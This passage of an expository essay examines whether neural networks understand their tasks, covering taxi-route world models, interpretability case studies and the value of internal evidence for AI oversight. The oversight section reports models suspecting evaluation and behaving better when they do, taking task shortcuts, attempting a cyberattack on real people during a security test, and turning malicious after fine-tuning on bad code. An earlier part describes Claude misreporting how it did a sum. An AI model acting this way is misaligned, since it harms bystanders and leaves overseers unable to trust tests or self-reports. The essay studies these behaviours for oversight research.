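On long routes, the repair removed about two thirds of the failures (from 8.5% to 2.7%). This is strong evidence that the network had a usable map but was losing track of its position. The evidence from detours is weaker, because the repair removed only about a quarter of the failures there. Some of the remaining failures may have a different cause. For example, the network stopped at the wrong place on 10.7% of a separate set of 10,000 routes with detours.

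The repair also wouldn't help a taxi company. The researchers found the true position by following the moves on a real map, and anyone with such a map can get directions from ordinary navigation software. The experiment is useful as a test of the diagnosis.

A more practical remedy would be to train on more long routes that are still far from their destination, but nobody has reported trying this. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, though, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) retrained smaller networks on the random walks, going through the data six times instead of once. When Beckmann and colleagues tested one of these networks, it kept to real streets on 96.7% of long routes and handled 77.5% of detours. Its internal map was about as good as the large network's, but it lost its place only about a third as often. Another of the smaller networks was also trained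 to predict its own next internal state, which encourages a network to keep a compact summary of where it is. It lost its place about a sixth as often as the large network and did slightly better on both tests.

### The networks trained on shortest routes

Vafa's original diagnosis fits the other two networks much better. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections from the shortest-route network and 17.1% from the network trained on routes that imitate traffic. Teleportation and attempts to read which streets connect the intersections usually failed on both networks.

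The 12.7% figure is the share of intersections that the averaging method identified on at least 90% of visits. A trained probe identified the shortest-route network's position correctly 92% of the time overall, in agreement with what Vafa's group found in 2024, so the activations do contain the position. But when the researchers used that probe's patterns for teleportation, the network made the right move only about a fifth of the time, so it seems to make little use of what the probe reads.

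The kind of training data seems to matter more than the amount. The network trained on imitation traffic learned a poor map even though it processed about 8.4 billion tokens, counting repeats, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk network. The shortest-route network also learned a poor map, but that might be because it trained on far less text than the random-walk network.

### What each diagnosis predicts

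The prediction that these networks would fail under detours was correct, and it didn't depend on why they failed. A company that read the 2024 paper had good reason not to use them during roadworks. The behavioral tests also ranked the three networks sensibly, since the two with poor internal maps did worst on detours. Supporters of the prediction-only view can fairly say that nobody had to examine a network's internals to learn this.

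The diagnosis matters more to someone who wants to repair the random-walk network or find out where else it will fail. If its map contained false streets, we would expect illegal turns at particular places, on short and long routes alike, and we could fix it by retraining it on those streets. The errors instead follow the pattern we would expect if the network loses track of its position: they come late in long routes, even without detours, and are very rare on short routes anywhere in the city.

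A tester could have found that pattern in the failures from behavior alone, by sorting them by route length and remaining distance. By looking inside the model, the researchers could explain the pattern and predict that adding one pattern to the activations would make the routes legal again, which sorting wouldn't have suggested. That is an advantage for the structural view, though people who accept the evidential version of the prediction-only view can use the finding too.

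Some of the disagreement about the random-walk network comes from definitions. Vafa and colleagues say that a network recovers a world model if it accepts every legal sequence of moves and no illegal ones. By that standard, a network that makes illegal turns hasn't recovered the map, whatever its activations contain. Beckmann and colleagues look for a faithful map that the network uses, and they find one. Both can be right, but only the second answer helps explain the errors. Beckmann and colleagues would rather ask how well a network represents the streets, tracks its position and finds its way to a destination than whether it has a world model.

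### From small networks to language models

These networks are small by current standards, and the worlds they were trained on are completely known, so the researchers could check every intersection against a list and every force against Newton's formula. Nobody has a comparable list or formula for medicine or law, so researchers can't simply repeat these tests on a language model that gives medical or legal advice.

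Both of Vafa's studies included small experiments with language models, though the models are now old. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about where three people were sitting when the clues were complete. The researchers then gave it pairs of different clue sets that left the same seating plans open, and asked which further statements were possible. Its answers were consistent in only 21% of sampled cases. Like the taxi networks, GPT-4 could do well on the usual task and still treat equivalent situations differently.

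In the orbit study, the researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet, along with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked the models to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas that best fitted them were not Newton's. Newton's law almost certainly appeared many times in the models' training data. But the prompt labeled the force values "outcomes" and never identified them as forces, so the task tested whether the models could recognize that the law applied as well as whether they had learned it.

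## The argument that adequate predictions bring understanding back

Queloz and Beckmann argue against the prediction-only view using the example of a doctor who asks a language model about a puzzling patient. A taxi company can check a network's directions against a street map, but the doctor has nothing comparable to check the model's answer against, since she wouldn't have asked if she already knew the diagnosis. They think she can't decide how far to trust the model without asking what it understands, even if she doesn't use the word "understands."

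They call this the reintroduction argument. It has five steps:

1. The doctor has to decide whether to trust the model about this patient, so its average accuracy is not enough.
2. Its past results help her only if she can pick out the past cases that resemble this one.
3. To do that, she has to know what the model's success depends on.
4. Only something that persists from case to case can support trust in a new case, so she has to consider the process inside the model that produces its answers.
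5. Any description that separates trustworthy processes from untrustworthy ones repeats the distinctions that people already use the word "understanding" to draw.

If all five steps are right, people who replace the question about understanding with good enough predictions will end up asking the same question in different words.

The argument is also aimed at people who want to describe models in purely mathematical terms. Queloz and Beckmann accept that such a description can be complete and correct, but it applies equally to an accurate diagnosis and a ludicrous one. Even if the doctor called everything the model does "pattern-matching", she would still have to distinguish pattern-matching that follows the causes of a disease from pattern-matching that follows the wording of medical articles.

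### Which past cases resemble this one?

Suppose the model got 95% of the questions right on a diagnosis test, and the doctor's patient is pregnant and has pain near her liver. According to the model's records (the figures are invented), it correctly diagnosed 97% of pregnant patients, 80% of patients with pain near the liver and 60% of patients whose cases puzzled their doctors. This patient belongs to all three groups. The doctor could look for past patients who do too, but she may find only two, or none.

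Queloz and Beckmann add that the resemblance between patients depends on what is causing their symptoms, which is what the doctor wants to find out. But even a doctor who knew the cause could pick the wrong cases, because she needs cases that the model processes similarly. They describe a study in which researchers trained GPT-2 to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The model did this reliably, but partly by using actors' names that happened to go with good or bad reviews in its training data. When the researchers replaced a name with one that went with the opposite verdict, the model's answer often changed. Someone who estimated the model's accuracy on a new review from its accuracy on past reviews of similar length and tone would have been comparing reviews by the wrong features.

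The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general form of this problem famous in the 1950s. He defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second claim implies that every emerald nobody examines before the date is blue. In the same way, a thousand correct diagnoses might fit both "this model is right about liver pain" and "this model is right about liver pain except in pregnant women", if none of the thousand patients was pregnant.

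Goodman answered that we rely on terms like "green" because we have used them successfully in past predictions. That is less reassuring for language models, because our habit of inferring a whole ability from a few good answers comes from experience with people.

Looking inside a model rules out some possibilities, but it doesn't remove Goodman's problem. The weights are the same for today's patient as for yesterday's, and researchers can change one part of the model to see what happens, which gives them evidence that another thousand correct answers would not. But they can still study a circuit (a set of parts that carry out a procedure together) on only a finite number of inputs, and a circuit that adds correctly up to 100 might do something else above 100.

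The first three steps are too strong as general claims. People can sometimes check an answer without trusting the process that produced it. For example, the Lean and Mathlib communities accepted the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis after computers checked it, without needing a view on what Claude understands about prime numbers. People can also estimate resemblance from the outside, as Zhou and colleagues did with some success when they rated what each question demands. The argument works best when nobody can check the answer in time and the case is unlike anything in the tests.

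### Hempel's dilemma about useful terms

In *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, Hempel (1958) asked why scientists talk about things they can't observe directly, such as magnetic fields, when their aim is to connect things they can observe. Terms for such things seem unnecessary if they fail to connect observations, but also if they succeed, because a law that connects the observations directly could then replace them. Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (1)* (2022) quotes Hempel's statement of this conclusion. The same reasoning seems to make "understands" unnecessary, whether or not it helps anyone predict what a model will do.

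Hempel's example begins with the rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks. The rule has exceptions, because some kinds of wood sink and a hollow iron ball can float. A better rule uses specific gravity:

specific gravity = weight / volume

An object floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. A hollow iron ball that weighs 800 grams and takes up 1,000 cubic centimeters has a specific gravity of 0.8. Water's is 1, so the ball floats. The new rule also covers materials and liquids that the old one didn't.

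Queloz and Beckmann claim that the doctor would still have to draw the distinction the word "understands" marks, even if she stopped using the word. Similarly, someone who replaces "specific gravity" with "weight divided by volume" still has to do the division.

Some useful terms cannot be replaced by a definition, and Hempel suggested that theoretical terms may be indispensable for inferences that are only probable. Suppose, for example, that ten findings tend to occur together in patients with a certain disease. A doctor who refused to name the disease could learn a separate rule for predicting each finding from each of the others, or 10 × 9 = 90 rules. A doctor who named it would need only 20, ten for inferring the disease from each finding and ten for predicting each finding from the disease. An eleventh finding would add 20 rules for the first doctor and only two for the second.

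The name saves this work because the findings occur together. If they didn't, relying on the name would lead the doctor to expect symptoms the patient doesn't have. Likewise, "understanding" is a useful term for language models only if the abilities people associate with it occur together in them.

### Keep the findings and drop the word

People who hold the evidential version of the prediction-only view, which allows any kind of evidence, can accept most of the argument so far. They can welcome hypotheses about a model's internal structure and test them like any others. What they deny is that the word, or a single verdict, adds anything. Once the doctor knows which parts of the model produce its diagnoses and when those parts fail, "so it understands the disease" doesn't improve her predictions:

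Pr(correct | findings, verdict) = Pr(correct | findings)

This holds whenever the findings settle the verdict. The word may even do harm, because it suggests other abilities that nobody has tested.

The philosopher Philipp Koralus holds a related view, that competence is what matters in the notion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) reply in *Why We Care About Understanding* that competence is hard to observe, since we usually see only a small part of what someone can do, so we look for understanding as a quicker guide. If a mechanic can explain how a faulty thermostat stops coolant from circulating and makes an engine overheat, we learn in a minute what it might otherwise take months of repairs to learn about the mechanic's competence.

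This is a good reply to the equation, which applies only to someone who has the findings. The doctor doesn't have them and probably never will, so a quick guide would be valuable to her. But such a guide works for the mechanic because people who explain engines well can usually say what will fix them. Much of Queloz and Beckmann's own evidence suggests that language models differ from people in this respect.

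The same paper raises a problem for step 5, because it accepts that dependable competence can rest on things other than understanding. Kepler predicted the planets successfully because he grasped their orbits, but Achilles wins battles mainly through strength, speed and reflexes. The doctor might likewise find a dependable basis for the model's answers without finding anything that resembles understanding. Queloz and Beckmann could answer that diagnosis is more like astronomy than fighting. That is plausible, but it limits step 5 to diagnosis and similar tasks, and the step then has to be defended for each kind of task.

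### Sound circuitry

Queloz and Beckmann don't want to apply the everyday concept of understanding to language models unchanged. We assume that a single understanding lies behind all of a person's abilities in a subject. They call language models "polyphonic" because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output, sometimes reinforcing and sometimes counteracting one another. They compare a model to a jury that must deliver a single verdict even though its members are replaced every day and have only their predecessors' notes to go on.

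Their replacement centers on what they call sound circuitry. The circuitry can include features (patterns of activation that stand for something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge), connections through which one feature makes another more or less active, and circuits. It is sound if its states correspond, and not by accident, to the parts of the subject that matter for the task, and if its steps use that correspondence. It would also have to give reliable answers across a stated range of cases if it controlled the output.

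On this account, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if it has sound circuitry, the case activates that circuitry, the model applies it correctly, and the circuitry controls the answer. These are claims about a mechanism, so experiments can falsify them.

Queloz and Beckmann wrote the definition for systems like language models, but its four conditions don't exclude simpler machines. EQUATION, the imaginary program that computes how far an object falls, seems to meet all four for falls in a vacuum, and a pocket calculator seems to meet them for arithmetic. This doesn't matter much if the purpose is to decide what to trust, because people are right to trust calculators. But many people would refuse to say that a calculator understands arithmetic, and they might reasonably object that Queloz and Beckmann have defined something other than understanding.

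### Tracing a diagnosis

Their medical example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The researchers told the model about a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly high. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's most likely answer was "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). The prompt hadn't mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, but both answers are signs of it.

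The model might have learned that words like those in the prompt often appear near "visual disturbances", or it might have gone from the symptoms to the disease and then from the disease to its other symptoms. To find out which, the researchers built a substitute for part of the network with 30 million features. Only a small fraction of these are active at once, which makes it easier to work out what each one represents. The researchers then traced which features activated which others.

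In the trace, the pregnancy features activated the preeclampsia features most strongly, with the blood pressure features second. The preeclampsia features in turn activated features for vision problems and protein in the urine. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, an alternative diagnosis, were also active.

Because the trace describes the substitute, the researchers tested it on Claude itself by suppressing the preeclampsia features. Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. This is good evidence that Claude used the diagnosis as an intermediate step, because suppressing it should have made little difference if Claude had gone straight from the words of the prompt to "visual disturbances".

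It is still a single case with textbook symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against trusting a model's medical answers on this basis without a human expert. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Substitutes can also be inaccurate. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) tested one for a smaller, 18-layer model on prompts where that model was right but not very confident. The substitute's top prediction matched the model's only half the time. The researchers add corrections for each prompt they study so that the outputs match, but the mechanisms may still differ.

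Another medical case was less clear. A 45-year-old man had been getting more tired and breathless for a month, and his ankles swelled in the evening. The model suggested asking about chest pain, which distinguishes well between two heart conditions. The researchers couldn't tell from the trace whether the model had compared the two. This limits how much step 4 can help the doctor, because she may need to know about the process inside the model, and even its developers may not be able to tell her.

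### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a number near 92. Another uses only the final digits to determine that the answer ends in 5, since 6 + 9 = 15. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, count a third mechanism, which works out the last two digits.

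Neither of the two main pathways could do the sum alone, but together they give the exact answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. If the estimate were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is ten too low.

A teacher who finds that a pupil adds whenever a problem contains "more" and subtracts whenever it contains "less" has good reason to think the pupil doesn't understand the problems. Claude's rough estimate, by contrast, is one part of a method of addition that works as a whole. A researcher who found only the estimate might wrongly conclude that Claude doesn't understand addition, a mistake Queloz and Beckmann call the heuristic exclusion fallacy. Rules of thumb don't automatically amount to understanding, though. Someone has to show that together they give the right answers across the cases that matter.

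The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But the trace showed the same pathways as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learns to explain sums by imitating written explanations but learns to do them through a different process.

Anyone who believed Claude's explanation would wrongly expect it to make the mistakes of a pupil who forgets to carry, whose answers are ten too low, and only in sums that require carrying. If Claude instead combines a rough size with a final digit, its wrong answers should sometimes be ten too high, and it should also make mistakes in sums without carrying. Someone could check this by giving the model many sums, but would probably not think to do so without having seen the trace.

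In this case Claude could do the sum and explain a correct way of doing it, but the two abilities were unconnected. In the potemkin experiments, models that defined a concept correctly often couldn't apply it. The doctor therefore can't rely on the test she would most naturally use with a human colleague, which is to ask for the reasoning behind a diagnosis and take a good explanation as a sign of general competence. A model's explanation may be medically sound and still reveal little about how the model reached this diagnosis or whether it will get the next one right.

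### One wrong answer, five possible causes

A model can give a wrong answer because it has no sound circuitry for the task, or because one of four things has gone wrong with the circuitry it has. Queloz and Beckmann propose three kinds of remedy:

| What went wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sound circuitry is absent | A model has only memorized its examples | More pretraining |
| It stays inactive | Rules for arithmetic in Llama 3 switch on only for certain ranges of numbers | Later training to coordinate what the model already has |
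| The model misapplies it | The taxi network has a good map but loses track of its position | Same as above |
| Other mechanisms outweigh it | A circuit for judging logical form loses to mechanisms that respond to how believable a statement is | Same as above |
| It has too little time | The model must answer without any intermediate reasoning | More reasoning before the answer |

The best evidence that the distinction matters comes from a task in which models had to balance parentheses. They failed when unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. When researchers strengthened the reliable mechanisms, accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 100%. Anyone who saw only the original score would have concluded that the models lacked the ability, and might have paid for much more training than necessary.

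Another study compared a base model with one that was given extra training in reasoning. The base model could already plan, check its work and backtrack, but it used these moves at the wrong times. When researchers trained a simple program to choose the next move and adjust the base model's activations to match, most of the difference in performance disappeared.

Queloz and Beckmann use two terms to describe such cases. The *depth* of a model's understanding is how accurate and general its circuitry is, and its *hold* is how reliably that circuitry controls what the model does. Suppose one model always uses its circuitry, which works for only 60% of questions, while a second has circuitry that works for every question but uses it only 60% of the time. Both score 60% if they get all the other answers wrong.

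Queloz and Beckmann say that only an inspection of the mechanism can separate the components of a performance like this. That is too strong. If the second model's lapses are random, it will answer 1 − 0.6 = 40% of questions wrongly on each try, and its chance of at least one right answer in four tries is

1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.97

The first model will still be at 60%. If the lapses depend on the wording of a question, a tester can reword it. Letting the model reason for longer directly tests the last cause in the table. It is much harder to tell from the outside whether circuitry stayed inactive or was active but outweighed.

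*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a lack of robustness is weak evidence against mental capacities in language models, and Queloz and Beckmann give several reasons to agree. They add that even an inactive circuit proves little, because another circuit may be performing the task. Researchers who searched GPT-2 twenty times for a circuit that could perform a certain task found several with little overlap. But if no wrong answer or inactive circuit counts against a claim of understanding, the claim no longer helps anyone predict what a model will do. People who say that a model is competent despite a failure should have to name an experiment that could prove them wrong. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms in the parentheses task was such an experiment.

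### A more doubtful earlier paper

In *Mechanistic Indicators*, Beckmann and Queloz had already rejected the yes-or-no question and distinguished three kinds of understanding. *Conceptual* understanding means having one feature for many appearances of the same thing, such as pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and descriptions of it in different languages. *State-of-the-world* understanding means representing facts and tracking changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. *Principled* understanding means replacing separate facts with the rule that connects them. Their main example is the small network that stopped relying on memorized sums and found a general method for modular addition that treats each number as an angle.

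The earlier paper is more pessimistic about trust. It describes each model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from memorized answers to general rules, and concludes that good circuits among so many shortcuts can't justify the trust we give to people, who look for a few principles that explain a lot. Queloz and Beckmann's later account puts more weight on which mechanisms control the answer than on how simple they are, so a messy combination can deserve trust within a tested range. This seems better suited to the doctor's problem, because she needs to know whether the model will be right about her patient. A messy method that works is more useful to her than a simple one that other mechanisms override.

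Neither paper gives her a single verdict on the model. According to the later one, someone who says that a model understands preeclampsia must also specify the task, the range of cases, and how deeply and firmly the model understands it. Ines and Tom had to settle nearly the same things before they could score their forecasts about drug interactions.

### Is the disagreement only about a word?

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that debates about whether AI understands often depend more on what people require of understanding than on the facts. For example, *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* (2022) argues that we don't need understanding to explain how AI systems behave. This claim and Queloz and Beckmann's position could both be true, although they sound contradictory, because the paper uses "understanding" for an inner grasp of meaning that involves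 awareness, and sound circuitry requires no awareness.

If they stopped using the word "understanding", Queloz and Beckmann could agree with a supporter of the evidential version about the preeclampsia trace, the two pathways for addition and the table of causes. They could also agree that the doctor would benefit from knowing how the model reached its answer. Whether to call the result a theory of understanding would then be mostly a question about words.

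Their disagreement with the indifferent version is about which experiments to run and how to repair a model, so it remains even when nobody uses the word "understand". Someone who holds that version sees no reason to find out how a model works as long as its answers are good, and so wouldn't have looked for a reliable mechanism behind the failures with parentheses.

Another remaining disagreement is whether a single summary of a model's abilities is useful. Queloz and Beckmann think today's models coordinate their abilities less reliably than people do, and they call the difference the "orchestration gap". Most of the mechanisms they cite come from small or older models, so the gap may be narrower in the leading models of late 2026. A hospital could measure the gap in the model it plans to use by testing separately, for each of a hundred diseases, how well the model explains the disease,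 diagnoses it and spots errors in other people's diagnoses. If the three scores rise and fall together across diseases, "it understands this disease" will be a useful shorthand for that model. Otherwise, doctors should ask about each ability separately.

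## What internal evidence adds for oversight

People who oversee AI systems have three jobs, as described in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*: they audit a model before its release, monitor it in use and investigate incidents. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body.) For each job they can study what the model does, look inside it, or both. Supporters of the structural view expect a look inside to improve predictions of how a model will generalize. Let B be everything an overseer knows about a model's behavior, and I a measurement of its internals. The measurement can help only if

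Pr(failure | B, I) ≠ Pr(failure | B)

and it does help if predictions that use I turn out to be more accurate. A measurement that repeats what the tests already showed adds nothing, however interesting it is.

### Same training, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data with the same procedure, varying only the random starting weights. On the standard test, the copies got an average of 75.9% of images right, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images.

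D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on new cases from the same source as the training data but differ on other cases. Misleading data is a different problem. They mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots, and any model trained on those pictures would probably have the same flaw. When the process is underspecified, the flaw depends partly on chance, so a fault in one model may be absent from the next.

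They found the same thing in medical models meant for real use. They tested ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' accuracy varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies whose probabilities were equally trustworthy for the four familiar cameras differed markedly on the new one, so a clinic that replaced its camera could not have used the original scores to tell which copy would work better.

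These results show that standard test scores are not enough, but they don't rule out relying on behavioral tests. The researchers found every one of these differences through behavioral tests they call stress tests, and they recommend more of them. Internal evidence becomes necessary when nobody has thought of the right stress test or can run it.

### When a model suspects a test

Testers find it very hard to reproduce the conditions a model encounters outside a test. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, the model considered whether someone was evaluating it in 96% of the runs of one test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

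A model can consider this possibility and reject it, or accept it and act as it would have anyway. But if suspicion does change what the model does, the test estimates

Pr(bad behavior | the model suspects a test)

and the overseer needs

Pr(bad behavior | the model believes the situation is real)

Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make the estimate for suspected tests more precise but leave the estimate for real use as uncertain as before. As with Goodman's emeralds, a record with no failures fits both "this model behaves well" and "this model behaves well when it suspects a test".

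There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The experiment was purely behavioral, so overseers can study some of the effect without looking inside the model. However, it is harder to remove a suspicion that the model formed by itself than to add a line announcing a test.

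Test results alone may not show why a model's behavior improved. AISI and Anthropic agree that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because of evaluation awareness.

Bad behavior in a test is still informative when the model suspects it is being tested, so that suspicion weakens good behavior as evidence more than bad behavior. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked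 in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning treats everything as a simulation.

Anthropic has tried to measure evaluation awareness using a model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript of an audit, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The score was high for 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 36% of those from the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. The method can also detect suspicions that the model never states.

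But cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. An overseer who reads "43%" knows to trust the audit less, but not how much less. Developers could find out by suppressing the internal signal of suspicion and rerunning the audit.

### Predicting a rule from attention

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built an experiment around exactly this question. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data:

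- **Counting:** the string has as many closing parentheses as opening ones.
- **Nesting:** the counts are equal, and at no point in the string have more parentheses closed than opened.

The string `(())` satisfies both rules. The string `)(` satisfies only the counting rule, because it closes a parenthesis before opening one. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and every network got at least 99% of such strings right.

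The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree. Sixty-six networks always followed the counting rule, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis. These 18 did not use that rule on familiar strings, many of which it would have misclassified. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training.

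To predict which rule a network would follow without using the new strings, the researchers looked at its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much information it takes from each earlier token. In some networks, a head's attention clearly separated the places where too many parentheses had closed from all the others. Of the networks with two or three layers that had such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Looking for such a head would still miss many networks, since 32% of those that mostly followed the rule didn't have one.

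The table shows how well three kinds of information identified the nesting networks among those held back for testing. The measure is discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Information | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

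The training settings were the number of layers, the number of heads, and the strength of a penalty on large weights. When the researchers had trained many networks with the same settings, those settings predicted the rule better than anything inside the network. With a new combination of layers and penalty, the settings were almost useless, while the internal evidence still beat guessing by about two thirds as much as before. A developer with a new frontier model is closer to the second situation, though a score of 0.73 would be a modest basis for a safety decision.

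Anyone could learn much the same thing in a second by typing )( into one of these networks. The researchers also knew both rules before they looked for heads that track nesting. General statistics, such as how concentrated the attention is, are more encouraging here because they contain no information about nesting. But a predictor still had to learn from networks whose rule the researchers knew, and nobody has 150 copies of a frontier model to train one on.

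The method also worked on 79 language models that turned statements into questions, though slightly less well. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that correctly moves the main verb's auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" One that moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" An attention head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted use of the correct rule with a discrimination of 0.76.

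The researchers sorted the attention heads in the parentheses networks by what they did on the new strings, and disabled their attention patterns. One type of head supported the nesting rule. Another type was just as good a sign of the rule but, unexpectedly, worked against it. Networks with these heads followed the rule more closely once the heads' attention patterns were disabled.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues got useful predictions from something that worked against the behavior they were predicting. This complicates the argument that trust has to rest on the process that produces the answer. They call their aim instrumentalist, meaning they accept an interpretation if it predicts behavior, whether or not it describes the true mechanism.

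### Signals the model uses

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion more favorable to internal mechanisms in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict which questions Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. One task asked whether an item's price lay between two other prices. Another asked the model to finish sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", where the right answer is Anna.

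They compared three sorts of evidence. The first was the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own answer, which someone can read off without looking inside. The second was an ordinary probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The third, called counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Use causal interventions to find where the model stores an intermediate result, such as which of the two names comes up again.
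2. Copy that part of the activations from a new question into questions the model is known to answer correctly.
3. If the outputs change as the intermediate result requires, predict that the model will get the new question right.

The researchers then changed details that should not matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign:

| Evidence | Prices in dollars | Prices in lira | Names, usual version | Names in another language |
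|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe was the best of the three on dollar prices, but a different currency symbol removed most of its advantage over guessing. When the researchers reworded the sentences with names, its discrimination fell to 0.44, slightly worse than chance. An overseer relying on it would then have been a little more suspicious of right answers than of wrong ones. Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions for eight of the ten changes in the study.

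This is the clearest evidence I know of that a particular kind of internal knowledge can beat both confidence and ordinary probes under a distribution shift, but it comes mostly from tasks whose mechanism researchers had already worked out. On MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects from algebra to international law, they knew little about the mechanism beyond how the model handles the multiple-choice format. The method did slightly worse than confidence on the usual questions (0.79 against 0.81) and slightly better after the researchers inserted distracting text (0.81 against 0.77). A doctor's questions are much more like MMLU than like the task with Anna and Ben. The comparison also left out predictors based on what each question demands, like those that accompany ability profiles, which need no access to the model's internals.

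Huang's group found that the most reliable predictors are signals the model uses, while Li's group found good predictors that the network doesn't use, or even works against. The two groups were predicting different things. Li's group wanted to tell one network from another, and a side effect of training may be enough for that. Huang's group wanted to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, which probably depends on whether the model's usual mechanism is working on that question.

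### Bad code and bad characters

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result they called *emergent misalignment*. A tester who checked only the model's code would have found the insecure code but missed the malicious answers.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

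To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of 2.1 million. They recorded which features became more active after the bad training, on 44 questions that might bring out bad behavior, and kept the 1,000 that looked most promising. They then strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model began to misbehave, and weakened the strongest candidates in the misaligned models to see whether those models stopped misbehaving.

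Of the ten features that stood out, the most powerful is usually active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several others concern sarcasm. The researchers propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. On this account, a bad character is more likely than a good one to write insecure code, so training on such code makes the model more likely to imitate a bad character in other ways too, such as by endorsing bank robbery.

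### A warning at 5%

The most relevant result for overseers came from mixing good and bad training data. Models trained on health advice began to misbehave in tests when 25% of the examples were bad, and models trained on code did so at 75%. But the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active with 5% bad examples, when the misbehavior score on these tests was still zero.

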